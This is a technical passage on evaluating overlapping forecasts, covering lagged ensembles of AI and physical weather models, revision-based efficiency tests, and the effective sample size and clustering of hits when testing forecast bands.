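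At a nominal lead time of two days, the members' true lead times range from zero to four days, so the most recent member starts at the moment it is meant to forecast. At a nominal eight days, they range from six to ten. This alone changes the ratio of spread to error as the nominal lead time changes. If the weather were a random walk with one step every 12 hours, an ideal forecaster's best estimates would have a ratio of 0.86 at two days and 0.36 at eight. A perfect model that simulated one outcome from each start time would have ratios of 1.46 and 1.10.

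Brenowitz and colleagues recognised that a ratio of 1 is not a valid target for a lagged ensemble, so they compared the AI models with a lagged ensemble from ECMWF's physical model instead. They wrote that they would avoid calling ensembles "under" or "over" dispersive, but their list of key points describes lagged ensembles of some AI models as "under-dispersive".

The AI model GraphCast had clearly lower error in single forecasts than Pangu-Weather and ECMWF's model, especially at longer lead times. But the three models were almost tied when judged as lagged ensembles, and GraphCast had the least spread for a given error. Brenowitz and colleagues suspected that its training was the reason. GraphCast's developers had trained it to minimise squared error over forecasts of up to three days, and the forecast that minimises expected squared error is the average of all possible outcomes, which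 leaves out storms that cannot be placed precisely.

They tested this explanation on another network, first training it on single six-hour steps and then extending the training in stages to 11 steps. At each stage, the spread fell relative to the error of the ensemble mean. Single forecasts became considerably more accurate, but the ensemble mean and the probabilistic score improved much less.

Because only the training changed, this is good evidence that longer training removed variability from the forecasts. Brenowitz and colleagues conclude that such training damages calibration. That conclusion is reasonable for a model that will supply ensemble members, which should look like real weather. But the model may still be a good source of best estimates. The calculations above show that successive best estimates are expected to have too little spread, and that improving them can make the ratio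 worse.

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, show how training on squared error causes this smoothing. Suppose the quantity to forecast has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the forecast has standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$ with it. The expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2 + 1 - 2\sigma\rho$$

which is smallest when $\sigma = \rho$. If the correlation is 0.6, the best forecast varies only 60% as much as the weather does and has a squared error of 0.64. A forecast with realistic variability has an error of 0.80. The "double penalty" of the title is the reason: a forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place incurs one error where the storm is missing and another where it should not be.

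Subich and colleagues retrained GraphCast with a loss function that separates errors in the strength of weather patterns from errors in their position. They then built nine-member lagged ensembles from forecasts for 2022. They say the usual target of 1 for the ratio of spread to error is "confounded" because the members are not interchangeable, but they still treat a larger ratio as generally better, reasoning that models like GraphCast have too little spread.

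That rule is sensible for models known to be too smooth, but it would also favour a model that adds random noise. In a mild example from their own results, a version retrained only on single six-hour steps had more spread but less skill than the version trained on up to 12 steps. The evidence for the 12-step version is stronger because it combines several measures. That version had a larger spread and a better probabilistic score than the original GraphCast, and the error of its ensemble mean hardly changed, whereas noise alone would have increased that error.

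### Giving newer forecasts more weight

Since newer forecasts are usually more accurate, an obvious remedy is to give them more weight. DelSole and colleagues derive the weights that minimise the squared error of the average. If $R$ is the matrix of covariances between the errors at different lead times and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, the weights are

$$\mathbf{w} = \frac{R^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}^{T}R^{-1}\mathbf{1}}$$

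For an ideal forecaster, this formula puts all the weight on the latest forecast. That gives the most accurate centre for a band, but the weighted spread of a single forecast is zero, so the band has no width.

Forecasts with noise of their own lead to less extreme weights. For two simulated forecasts of a random walk, made one and two steps ahead, the best weights are 3/4 for the newer and 1/4 for the older. DelSole and colleagues show that in other cases some of the best weights are negative. This is most likely when errors grow quickly and are highly correlated across lead times, because subtracting part of an older forecast then cancels some of the error in a newer one.

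Brenowitz and colleagues suggest extending the comparison of spread and error to weighted ensembles by treating each weight as the probability that its member is correct. This doesn't work for negative weights, even though they improve the mean, because a probability cannot be negative and the weights can produce a negative variance. A forecaster can use the weights to center the band, but needs past errors at each lead time to set its width.

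### A 95% band that its developers withdrew

Overlapping predictions also occur outside forecasting. Many models divide a long recording into overlapping windows, make predictions for each window, and average the predictions where windows overlap. Akhtar, Parashar and colleagues (2026) built such a model in *Concordance-Optimal Continuous Music Emotion Estimation* to estimate the emotion listeners hear in a song. It predicts arousal (calm to excited) and valence (negative to positive) every half second. Each window lasts 16 seconds and a new one starts every two seconds, so up to eight windows cover any moment.

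Earlier versions of the software drew a band extending 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the mean of these predictions and labelled it a "95% band". Akhtar and colleagues have removed the label, explaining that the spread measures disagreement among predictions from a single deterministic model and that nothing in its calculation gives the band 95% coverage.

These windows all include the music at the moment being forecast, so the errors don't come from information that arrived after the forecast was made. As with retrained networks, the spread doesn't capture any error that all the forecasts share. Akhtar and colleagues plotted the model's predictions against listeners' ratings for two songs and found that the predictions followed the rise and fall of arousal but at the wrong overall level.

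The replacement does not use the spread. Akhtar and colleagues measured the model's absolute errors on songs that they had not used to fit its weights, and set the band's half-width to the value that about 95% of those errors did not exceed. The half-width was 0.219 for arousal and 0.211 for valence, on a scale from 0 to 1, at every moment of every song. This method, called split conformal prediction, guarantees at least the nominal coverage on average if the errors used to set the width are exchangeable with the new ones.

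They then counted hits at 28,796 moments in 456 other songs.

| | Arousal | Valence |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal coverage | 95% | 95% |
| Coverage over all moments | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Coverage for the tenth-percentile song | 78.3% | 68.1% |

Akhtar and colleagues attribute the shortfall to differences between songs and to the similarity of neighbouring moments within a song, which makes the 13,832 calibration errors equivalent to far fewer independent ones. Another possible cause is that they also used the calibration songs to decide when to stop training. The chosen model may therefore fit those songs slightly better than new ones, which would make the band too narrow.

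They do not report how often the old band contained the listeners' ratings, so the table does not show how much the replacement improved coverage. It does show how large an error a band for this model has to allow for, because an interval about 0.43 wide on a scale of length 1 still contained fewer than 95% of the ratings. The old band would have been that wide only if the overlapping predictions had a standard deviation of about 0.11.

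### What the spread of overlapping forecasts can measure

Akhtar and colleagues kept the spread as a measure of stability, and the software now labels it that way. Stability matters to anyone who has to act before the last forecast. An operator who commits a power station at 8 o'clock may want to know how much the forecast for noon usually changes between 8 and 11 o'clock, because changing the plan costs money. The differences between past forecasts measure this directly, without any assumption about the outcome.

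The spread can also help rank cases by difficulty. Hoffman and Kalnay found a strong correlation between the spread of their ensembles and the loss of predictability, and could predict when individual forecasts would lose their skill. In *Lagged average forecasting, some operational considerations* (Hoffman and Kalnay, 1984), they suggest using the information in each initial ensemble to estimate how predictable that case is.

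The spread shows which periods are harder to forecast when the size of recent news indicates the size of the news to come. If the steps of a random walk double in size during a storm, both the spread and the error double, although the band is always too narrow. The spread is misleading when the important news has a known date. Forecasts of an exchange rate may hardly move in the days before a central bank's decision because everyone is waiting for it, so the spread is smallest just before the largest errors.

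Averaging overlapping predictions can be useful even if their spread is not. In *Machine learning prediction of plasma behavior from discharge configurations on WEST*, Wan, Almuhisen and colleagues (2026) predict how the plasma in a fusion experiment will respond to planned settings. They use 1,024-millisecond windows that start every 512 milliseconds, and average the predictions where windows overlap. When they tested different steps between windows, more overlap gave a smaller squared error, because averaging cancels errors that differ from window to window. Averaging also flattens brief peaks, which they give as one reason their model underestimates two of the six quantities it predicts.

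They call the plotted quantity a variance, but they computed it from the differences between predictions and measurements. It is therefore a mean squared error and, unlike the spread, includes errors that the windows share. The evidence that successive forecasts contain about the forecaster's quality lies in the order and direction of their revisions, which the spread does not capture.

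## Testing overlapping forecasts by their revisions

The operator's four forecasts for noon, 103, 99, 101 and 105 units, would have the same spread in any order. If they had been issued in the order 99, 101, 103 and 105, they would have risen by 2 units every hour. One such morning would prove little, but if increases usually followed increases, the operator could have predicted the later increases and should have included them in earlier forecasts. Overlapping forecasts can therefore be tested by their revisions, where a revision is the newer forecast of a moment minus the older one. Unlike the band in the previous section, this test does not require the forecasts to be exchangeable.

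### The revision identity

Write $f_1, \dots, f_H$ for the forecasts of one moment in order of issue, and $d_k = f_k - f_{k-1}$ for the revisions. Suppose each forecast is the expected value of the outcome $y$, given the information available at its origin. A forecaster who expected the next forecast to be higher would already have raised the current one, so

$$\mathrm{E}\left[d_k \mid \text{information at origin } k-1\right] = 0$$

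Revisions therefore average zero and are uncorrelated with anything the forecaster already knew, including all earlier forecasts and revisions. The same is true of the error that remains after the last forecast. Mathematicians call a sequence of forecasts with this property a martingale.

As the previous section showed for two forecasts, the squared error of the older one then equals, on average, the squared revision plus the squared error of the newer one. Applying this to each revision in turn gives the revision identity:

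$$\mathrm{E}\left[(y-f_1)^2\right] = \sum_{k=2}^{H}\mathrm{E}\left[d_k^2\right] + \mathrm{E}\left[(y-f_H)^2\right]$$

If the squared revisions add up to more than the fall in expected squared error, the forecaster is changing the forecast more than the gain in accuracy justifies.

Suppose three operators each forecast noon demand at 9, 10 and 11 o'clock, always starting at 100 units. News between 9 and 10 raises or lowers demand by 4 units, news between 10 and 11 by 2, and news after 11 by 1. Rises and falls are equally likely and independent. The efficient operator includes all the news so far in each forecast. The overreacting operator changes the forecast by 6 units at 10 o'clock instead of 4, then corrects the mistake at 11. The slow operator changes it by only 2 units at 10 and makes the rest of the change at 11.

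| Expected square | Efficient | Overreacting | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision at 10 o'clock | 16 | 36 | 4 |
| Revision at 11 o'clock | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Error of the 11 o'clock forecast | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the three rows above | 21 | 45 | 13 |
| Error of the 9 o'clock forecast | 21 | 21 | 21 |

Only the efficient operator satisfies the identity. The other two have correlated revisions, so their squared error also includes twice the covariance. The covariance is −12 for the overreacting operator and 4 for the slow one, and the squared error is 21 in both cases. All three operators issue the same forecasts at 9 and 11, so comparing their accuracy at those times would not distinguish them.

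### Correlated revisions in economic forecasts

Economists call forecasts of one target made at successive times fixed-event forecasts. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, proposed testing whether the revisions and errors of such forecasts are uncorrelated with past revisions. He called this weak efficiency, because it requires only that forecasters use the information in their own past forecasts. They have that information, so a persistent correlation is a fault. In the example, for each unit the slow operator revises at 10 o'clock, the expected revision at 11 is another unit in the same direction. For the overreacting operator, it is a third of a unit in the opposite direction.

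Nordhaus applied the test to macroeconomic, energy-consumption and oil-price forecasts, and found positively correlated revisions in 50 of 51 tests, which means the forecasters adjusted too slowly. If revisions were uncorrelated and the tests independent, the chance of such a lopsided result would be less than one in a trillion. The tests were probably not independent, since oil-price shocks affect all three kinds of forecast, but the result is still hard to explain by chance.

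The forecasters may have smoothed their revisions deliberately. Nordhaus considered that forecasters might do this to gain a reputation for stability, according to Goodwin and Tian's *A State Space Approach to Evaluate Multi-horizon Forecasts* (2017).

Noise has the opposite effect, making successive revisions negatively correlated, because an independent random error in one forecast enters the next revision with its sign reversed. Goodwin and Tian built a model that separates new information from bias and from errors unrelated to the outcome. They applied it to forecasts of Melbourne's daily maximum temperature, issued up to 14 days ahead. The forecasts contained errors of this last kind, but new information accounted for most of the revisions in the last seven days. The most information arrived six days ahead, which they suggest may be the best time for users to start planning with the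 forecasts.

### Bounds across lead times

Patton and Timmermann (2012), in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*, test forecasts from all lead times together. If the forecasts are expected values, then as the target approaches, their mean squared error cannot rise and their covariance with the outcome cannot fall. Their variance cannot fall either, because forecasts based on more information vary more from case to case. Revisions between more widely separated origins must be at least as large, on average, as revisions between closer ones.

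Another bound limits the size of each revision by its relation to the outcome:

$$\mathrm{Var}(d_k) \leq 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(y, d_k)$$

For an efficient forecaster, the covariance equals the variance of the revision, so the bound holds with a margin. The table shows three of the bounds applied to the operators.

| Quantity | Bound | Efficient | Overreacting | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error at 9, 10 and 11 | Cannot rise | 21, 5, 1 | 21, 9, 1 | 21, 9, 1 |
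| Variance of the forecast at 9, 10 and 11 | Cannot fall | 0, 16, 20 | 0, 36, 20 | 0, 4, 20 |
| Variance of the 11 o'clock revision, and twice its covariance with demand | Cannot exceed twice the covariance | 4 and 8 | 8 and −8 | 8 and 24 |

The bound on the mean squared error, the most familiar of these measures, detects neither fault. The other two bounds detect the overreacting operator but not the slow one.

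A regression of the latest forecast on the earliest one and the revisions in between can detect the slow operator. Every slope should be 1, but here the slope on the 10 o'clock revision is 2 for the slow operator and two thirds for the overreacting one.

The test would miss both faults if it used the outcome in place of the latest forecast and added the final revision to the regression, because the 11 o'clock forecast has already corrected them. Patton and Timmermann found the same difference in simulations where only the older forecasts contained noise. The regression on outcomes rejected efficiency in 9% to 12% of samples, about the 10% expected by chance, while the regression on the latest forecast rejected it in 54% to 66%.

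In the 2011 version of their paper, Patton and Timmermann applied these tests to the Greenbook, the forecasts prepared by staff of the US Federal Reserve. The data covered economic growth and two measures of inflation over 79 quarters between 1981 and 2000, with six forecasts of each quarter. A conventional regression of the outcome on the latest forecast showed no significant fault in any of the three series, but the combined multi-horizon tests rejected efficiency for all three at the 5% level. For one inflation measure, the forecasts varied more at long lead times than at short ones, the opposite of what efficiency implies. Central banks often forecast on an assumed path for interest rates. Such forecasts can differ from the staff's true expectations, and Patton and Timmermann did not adjust for this.

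### Movement and uncertainty in probability forecasts

The revision identity has a simple form when the forecast is the probability of an event. The outcome is then 1 or 0, and a forecast probability $\pi$ has expected squared error $\pi(1-\pi)$. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, call this quantity "uncertainty" and the sum of squared revisions "movement". For a forecaster who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

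The paper illustrates this with two tosses of a fair coin. The probability of two heads starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then moves to zero or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, equal to the initial uncertainty.

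Revisions are easier to test when the forecasts are probabilities, because a probability implies its own expected squared error. Someone whose probability swings between 1% and 99% a hundred times is almost certainly updating badly. The same swings in the expected value of an investment could be reasonable if the investment might gain or lose billions. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values can be very likely under some process. A tester therefore needs the outcomes or the forecaster's own variances to judge whether revisions of a numerical forecast are too large.

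A 2019 version of the paper compared three sources of probabilities. If the ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction is above 1, the probabilities moved too much.

| Source | Events | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3,408 volunteers forecasting world events, 2011–2014 | 291 | 1.20 |
| The FanGraphs baseball algorithm, 2006–2010 | 11,753 games | 0.93 |
| Prices on the Betfair betting market, 2006–2014 | 286,257 sports events | 1.05 |

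The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% too much. Careless reporting alone could explain this only if random errors had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points when the true belief was 50%, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausible. Volunteers whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year also tended to have this problem in the second half. Excluding very small trades lowered the Betfair ratio to 1.01, so that market was closer to efficient than it first appears.

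The volunteers overreacted, whereas the forecasters in Nordhaus's study adjusted too slowly. The strength of the news might explain part of the difference. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. But the two groups also differed in their incentives and in what they forecast, so the strength of the news may not be the reason.

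Augenblick and Rabin's test can find faults that a calibration check misses. If a forecaster bases each probability only on the latest piece of evidence, events given a 70% chance may still happen 70% of the time at every lead time, but the probabilities move far too much. The test can't detect faulty revisions from 50%, where uncertainty is greatest, by looking at those revisions alone. Any revision from 50% reduces uncertainty by exactly the square of the revision, so a forecaster who always moves from 50% to 75% passes until the outcomes are included.

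### Limits of revision tests

Forecasts can pass these tests even when their bands have the wrong width. Suppose the news after 11 o'clock changes demand by 10 units instead of 1. The efficient operator's revisions stay the same, and the identity still holds (120 = 16 + 4 + 100). But a band extending 3 units either side of the 11 o'clock forecast would now contain none of the outcomes instead of all of them. Hoogerheide, Ravazzolo and van Dijk, in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk Using Forecasts for Multiple Horizons*, extend the multi-horizon approach from the mean to value-at-risk, a loss that a bank should exceed only with a small stated probability.

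Passing also doesn't show that a forecaster used all the available information. Suppose an operator misses the news between 9 and 10 on half of all days, at random, and catches up at 11. The expected squared revisions are 8 and 12, and the last squared error is 1. These again add up to 21, so the operator passes, although the 10 o'clock forecast has a mean squared error of 13 instead of 5. Augenblick and Rabin note that their test has the same limitation, and suggest it can be an advantage, because a rational person may not have seen some of the evidence.

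The tests also need many target moments. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 between successive revisions at the 5% level requires about 200 independent pairs, and even a large set of revisions may contain far fewer independent pairs than that. In *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, Nordhaus and Durlauf examined about 1,200 forecast adjustments, but these came from four forecasters and their consensus over only five years, so many responded to the same events. In *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, Krüger and Plett (2024) had 1,307 forecasts of German economic growth for only about 32 target years, and they point out that errors for the same year are generally dependent. In *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, Clements (1997) suggests pooling revisions across targets when there are few forecasts of each, which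 gives the test more power.

Statistical agencies revise economic data for years after first publishing them, so the tester has to decide which version the forecaster was trying to predict. Croushore (2012), in *Comment*, found that a test of American inflation forecasts rejected the hypothesis of no bias far more often with first-release figures than with later ones, and that the results also depended on the years included. Using the latest forecast in place of the outcome avoids having to choose a version, but then the test checks only whether the forecasts are consistent with each other. Patton and Timmermann acknowledge that well-constructed forecasts of an invented series, unrelated to the real one, would pass.

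Finally, the tests assume that the forecaster reports an expected value, which is the best forecast under squared error and some other loss functions. An operator who fears a shortage might instead report the level that demand has only a 10% chance of exceeding. If demand is a random walk with normal steps of variance 1, that level is 2.56 units above the expected value four hours ahead and 1.28 units above it one hour ahead. The reports would drop by 1.28 units on average over those three hours, and the operator would fail the test without making a mistake. A weather model that simulates one possible outcome from each origin would also fail, even if it were perfect, because the random detail in each run makes successive revisions negatively correlated.

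## How much evidence a count of hits contains

Revision tests cannot show whether a band has the right width, so a forecaster still has to count how many outcomes fall inside their bands. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of independent cases, which can be far smaller than the number of forecasts. A thousand hourly forecasts made a day ahead may contain no more evidence than 42 independent ones.

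### Independent hits

If the hits are independent and the band's true coverage is $p$, the observed coverage of $N$ bands has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

If the true coverage is 95%, the share of outcomes that fall inside their bands has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points with 100 independent cases and 0.7 points with 1,000. A test at the 5% significance level needs about 185 independent cases to have an 80% chance of detecting that a 95% band really covers 90%, and about 1,030 to detect that it covers 93%.

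The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed coverage works badly near 100%. After 13 hits in 13 bands, it has no width at all, as if the forecaster were certain that the band never misses. The Wilson interval avoids this by including every true coverage that would put the observed coverage $\hat{c}$ within $z$ standard errors of it:

$$\frac{1}{1+z^2/N}\left[\hat{c}+\frac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{c}(1-\hat{c})}{N}+\frac{z^2}{4N^2}}\right]$$

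With $z = 1.96$, 13 hits in 13 give an interval from 77% to 100%. The 6 hits in 13 that Bracher and colleagues found for wind speed give an interval from 23% to 71%, which excludes 95% despite the short series. For 90 hits in 100, the interval runs from 82.6% to 94.5% and just excludes 95%.

Bank regulation produced the best-known test of a miss count. For a bank's value-at-risk, a miss is a loss larger than the forecast, which should happen on, say, only 1% of days. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the observed misses are under the observed miss rate and under the promised one. With $x$ misses in $N$ forecasts, a promised miss rate $q$ and an observed rate $\hat{q} = x/N$, the statistic is

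$$LR = 2\ln\frac{\hat{q}^{\,x}(1-\hat{q})^{N-x}}{q^{\,x}(1-q)^{N-x}}$$

The likelihood-ratio statistic for comparing the observed miss rate with the expected rate $q$ is zero when the two agree and grows as they diverge. If $q$ is correct and the misses are independent, the statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time in large samples. Ten misses from 100 bands with $q$ = 5% give 4.13, which is just significant at the 5% level. For a small ensemble, $q$ should be the miss rate expected at that ensemble size, which is 17% for four exchangeable members, for example.

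The test often misses serious faults. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, cites Kupiec's calculations for a bank whose losses exceed its 1% value-at-risk on 3% of days. The test detects this fault only 65% of the time with one year of daily data, and about 90% of the time with two years.

Regulators knew of this weakness when they adopted a simpler count. The Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) told national supervisors to accept up to four misses in 250 days, to ask questions at five to nine, and to presume the model is faulty at ten or more. It names independence between days as the main assumption. The Committee chose to test one-day losses, although its capital rules use ten-day losses, because banks change their holdings too much in ten days for a fair comparison. Testing one-day losses also avoids overlap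 between the periods tested.

### Why overlapping forecasts miss together

A forecast of demand 24 hours ahead goes wrong because of unexpected events during those 24 hours. The forecast issued an hour later shares 23 of those hours. A single event, such as a storm or a power station tripping, can therefore push demand outside the bands of both forecasts and of many others issued the same day.

For a random walk, an ideal forecast's error is the sum of the 24 steps after the forecast is issued. The errors of two forecasts issued $k$ hours apart share $24-k$ of those steps, so their correlation is $1-k/24$. This is 0.96 for forecasts one hour apart, 0.5 for 12 hours and zero for 24 hours or more.

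The forecaster cannot remove this correlation. At 1 p.m. today, nobody knows the error of the forecast made at noon for noon tomorrow, so the 1 p.m. forecast cannot correct for it. By noon tomorrow the error is known, and an ideal forecaster uses it, so the errors of forecasts made from then on are uncorrelated with it. *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management* (Diebold, Gunther and Tay, 1998) describes this as the usual structure of optimal $h$-step errors, which can be correlated up to lag $h-1$ but not beyond.

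The same limit applies to a band built from a lagged ensemble, where $h$ is the longest lead time. Hits from the operator's four-forecast bands can therefore be related when they are up to three hours apart.

### The effective number of cases

Positive correlation between hits makes their average less precise. Write $\rho_k$ for the correlation between hits $k$ steps apart. When the series is much longer than the overlap, the effective sample size is approximately

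$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+2\sum_{k\geq 1}\rho_k}$$

This is the number of independent hits that would give the same standard error. Each correlation counts twice because every case has neighbours $k$ steps before and after it.

Suppose a forecaster issues 1,000 hourly forecasts, each 24 hours ahead, and the correlation between hits falls linearly to zero at lag 24. The correlations at lags 1 to 23 add up to 11.5, so the denominator is 24 and the effective sample size is about 42. The standard error at 95% coverage rises from 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points. An observed coverage of 90% would be more than seven standard errors from 95% if the hits were independent. With this correlation, it is only 1.5 standard errors away, so it is no longer clear evidence that the band has failed.

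That calculation usually understates the evidence because it gives the hits the same correlations as the errors of a random walk. A hit records only whether an error is small enough to fall within the band, not its sign or exact size, so hits are much less correlated than errors. If two normal errors have a correlation of 0.5, the corresponding hits for correct 95% bands have a correlation of only 0.14. For an ideal forecaster of a random walk with normal steps, the 1,000 hits contain about as much evidence as 93 independent ones.

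| Correlation between the 1,000 hits | Effective sample size | Standard error at 95% coverage | Wilson interval for an observed 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.7 points | 88.0% to 91.7% |
| Hits from ideal forecasts of a random walk | 93 | 2.3 points | 82.3% to 94.6% |
| Falls linearly to zero at lag 24 | 42 | 3.4 points | 77.3% to 96.0% |

The evidence in a count of hits depends on the series as much as on the overlap between forecasts. In the autoregression used earlier, where each value keeps half of the previous one, most of the error comes from the last few shocks before the target. So although forecasts 24 hours ahead overlap just as much, 1,000 of their hits contain about as much evidence as 730 independent ones.

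Correlations between real hits can also last longer than in these examples. If the bands are too narrow throughout a stormy fortnight, misses will cluster over far more than 24 hours. The forecaster therefore has to estimate the correlations from the record of hits and misses, which is difficult because misses are rare. A thousand bands with 95% coverage produce about 50 misses, and for the random walk these fall in only about 13 unbroken runs.

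### Testing whether misses cluster

Clustered misses can be a fault in the forecast. Suppose a band for demand one hour ahead misses for 36 consecutive hours every month and never at any other time. Its coverage is 95%, but after the first few misses anyone could predict the next one. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, objected that most work on interval forecasts tested only the overall coverage. His stricter standard requires each band to have the promised probability of a hit, given everything known when the forecaster issued it. If one-step forecasts meet this standard, their hits are independent.

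His independence test compares the miss rate after a miss with the miss rate after a hit. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of times that state $i$ is followed by state $j$, where 1 is a miss and 0 is a hit. The miss rates are $\pi_0 = n_{01}/(n_{00}+n_{01})$ after a hit, $\pi_1 = n_{11}/(n_{10}+n_{11})$ after a miss and $\pi$ overall. The statistic, equivalent to the likelihood ratio in *Data-Driven Risk Measurement by SV-GARCH-EVT Model* (2022), is

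$$LR_{\text{ind}} = 2\left[n_{00}\ln\frac{1-\pi_0}{1-\pi} + n_{01}\ln\frac{\pi_0}{\pi} + n_{10}\ln\frac{1-\pi_1}{1-\pi} + n_{11}\ln\frac{\pi_1}{\pi}\right]$$

For example, a series of 1,000 one-step forecasts might have 50 misses, of which 15 come immediately after another miss. If misses were independent, there would be only two or three such pairs. The miss rate is 30% after a miss and 3.7% after a hit, and the statistic is about 36, far above the critical value of 3.84. Kupiec's test would not reject the model, because the overall miss rate is exactly 5%.

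Adding the two statistics gives a joint test of coverage and independence, with a critical value of 5.99. Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, compared this test with the coverage test in samples of 250 days. He simulated returns with changing volatility and set the 1% value-at-risk from the previous 500 returns, a common method that responds slowly to such changes. The coverage test detected this fault in 23% of simulations and the joint test in 33%, so even the joint test missed it in most one-year samples.

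When forecasts overlap, the independence test has the opposite problem and rejects good forecasts. With ideal 24-hour forecasts of a random walk and correct 95% bands, the chance of a miss is 73% if the forecast issued an hour earlier also missed. These forecasts still meet Christoffersen's standard, because the second forecast is issued 23 hours before the earlier miss occurs. But the test treats that miss as already known, so it will almost always reject the forecasts if the series is long.

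*Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (2025) applies these tests to forecasts of the American economy at several horizons. Forecasts of output growth and interest rates rarely had both correct coverage and independent misses, especially at longer horizons. If forecasters issued multi-step forecasts every period, the overlap alone would produce this pattern, so failures at long horizons are weak evidence against the models, weaker than failures one step ahead.

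The test is also unsuitable when volatility follows a regular daily cycle, as Clements and Taylor (2003) show in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, where they use a regression-based test instead. Pooling several series can make independent misses look clustered. Suppose two equally long series have independent misses, one at a rate of 2% and the other at 20%. In the pooled data, the miss rate is 18% after a miss and 10% after a hit, because most misses come from the second series. *Volatility in Prediction Markets* (2026) avoids this by counting pairs of misses within each contract and comparing the count with the number expected if that contract's misses fell at random.

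### Allowing for overlap

The simplest remedy is to keep every $h$-th forecast. With hourly forecasts 24 hours ahead, the analyst might keep only those issued at noon. The periods they cover do not overlap, so an ideal forecaster's hits are independent, and both Kupiec's and Christoffersen's tests are valid again. Any clustering that remains is evidence of a fault in the model.

This discards 23 forecasts out of 24. Diebold and colleagues suggest keeping them all by dividing the series into $h$ subsamples, one for each starting point, and testing each at a significance level of $\alpha/h$. The analyst rejects calibration if any subsample fails. The chance of a false alarm is then at most $\alpha$, however the subsamples are related, because it cannot exceed the sum of the false-alarm chances of the $h$ tests.

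They concede that splitting is inefficient but expect it to do little harm with the huge datasets available in finance. The harm is considerable with 1,000 hourly forecasts. Each of the 24 subsamples has about 42 cases and is tested at the 0.2% significance level. A test for too many misses would reject only if some subsample had at least 8 misses, which means coverage of 81% or less. Each subsample also contains a single hour of the day, so a subsample may fail because coverage differs between hours.

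*Real-time VaR Calculations for Crypto Derivatives in kdb+/q* (2023) tests 413 one-day risk forecasts, issued hourly over 19 days, and acknowledges that splitting them into 24 groups would be the best way to remove the overlap. Each group would contain about 17 forecasts. If the promised miss rate were 5%, each group would average less than one miss, which is too few to test that rate.

A second approach keeps the whole series and corrects the standard error. Let $u_t$ be 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, minus the observed coverage. The Newey–West estimate of the variance of the coverage is

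$$\frac{1}{N^2}\left[\sum_t u_t^2 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(1-\frac{k}{K+1}\right)\sum_t u_t u_{t+k}\right]$$

The second term adds the correlations up to lag $K$. The weights shrink as the lag grows, which keeps the estimate from becoming negative but also makes it too small. In the example with linearly falling correlations, setting $K$ to 23, the longest lag with any correlation, gives a standard error about 18% too small on average. Doubling $K$ to 46 reduces the shortfall to 9% but makes the estimate noisier.

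An analyst can also use a block bootstrap. This method cuts the series into blocks of consecutive hits and misses, draws blocks at random with replacement until they make a series of the original length, and computes the new series' coverage. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much coverage varies by chance. The blocks have to be longer than the overlap to preserve most of the clustering. With blocks of 48 hours, 1,000 hours contain only about 20 blocks, so the resulting interval is rough.

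### An audit of overlapping windows

In *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026) studied classifiers that recognise activities such as walking or sitting from overlapping windows of wearable-sensor recordings. They measured how much the overlap distorts a test and how well robust errors correct the distortion.

The simulations tested, at the 5% level, whether one of two classifiers was more accurate than the other. Each was right 80% of the time, so every significant result was a false positive.

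| Overlap between neighbouring windows | False positives, treating windows as independent | False positives with robust errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| 75% | 16.9% | 7.2% |

Robust errors removed most of the excess, but some remained at 75% overlap, even with $K$ at least twice the longest lag at which windows share data. A repeat with new random seeds gave similar results (16.9% and 7.9% in the last row).

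They then compared two real classifiers on recordings from 51 people in one dataset and 22 in another. Increasing the overlap between windows from zero to 75% produced nearly four times as many windows but only 1.75 to 1.94 times as much information, measured by the fall in the variance of the estimated difference. The extra windows helped, but an analyst who treated them as independent would have reported intervals that were too narrow, since the correct intervals were 1.22 to 1.66 times as wide.

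These figures do not transfer directly to forecast bands, because they describe differences in accuracy between classifiers, not coverage. Hourly day-ahead forecasts also overlap more, by 96% between neighbours. But in both settings, the false positives arise because neighbouring cases share data.

In another simulation, where the aim was to judge the classifiers on new people, treating windows as independent gave 72.4% false positives. Using standard errors robust to overlap lowered this only to 66.2%, while averaging each person's results and comparing people gave 5.5%. Similarly, an analyst who pools forecasts across stations to judge how a weather model performs at new ones needs many stations, and more hours at the same few cannot replace them.

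### Checking the results repeatedly

The tests so far assume that the analyst fixes the number of forecasts in advance. In practice, forecasters watch their results and test when something looks wrong. If an analyst applies a 5% test to accumulating independent data at ten equally spaced times, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. If the analyst keeps testing, a false alarm eventually becomes almost certain.

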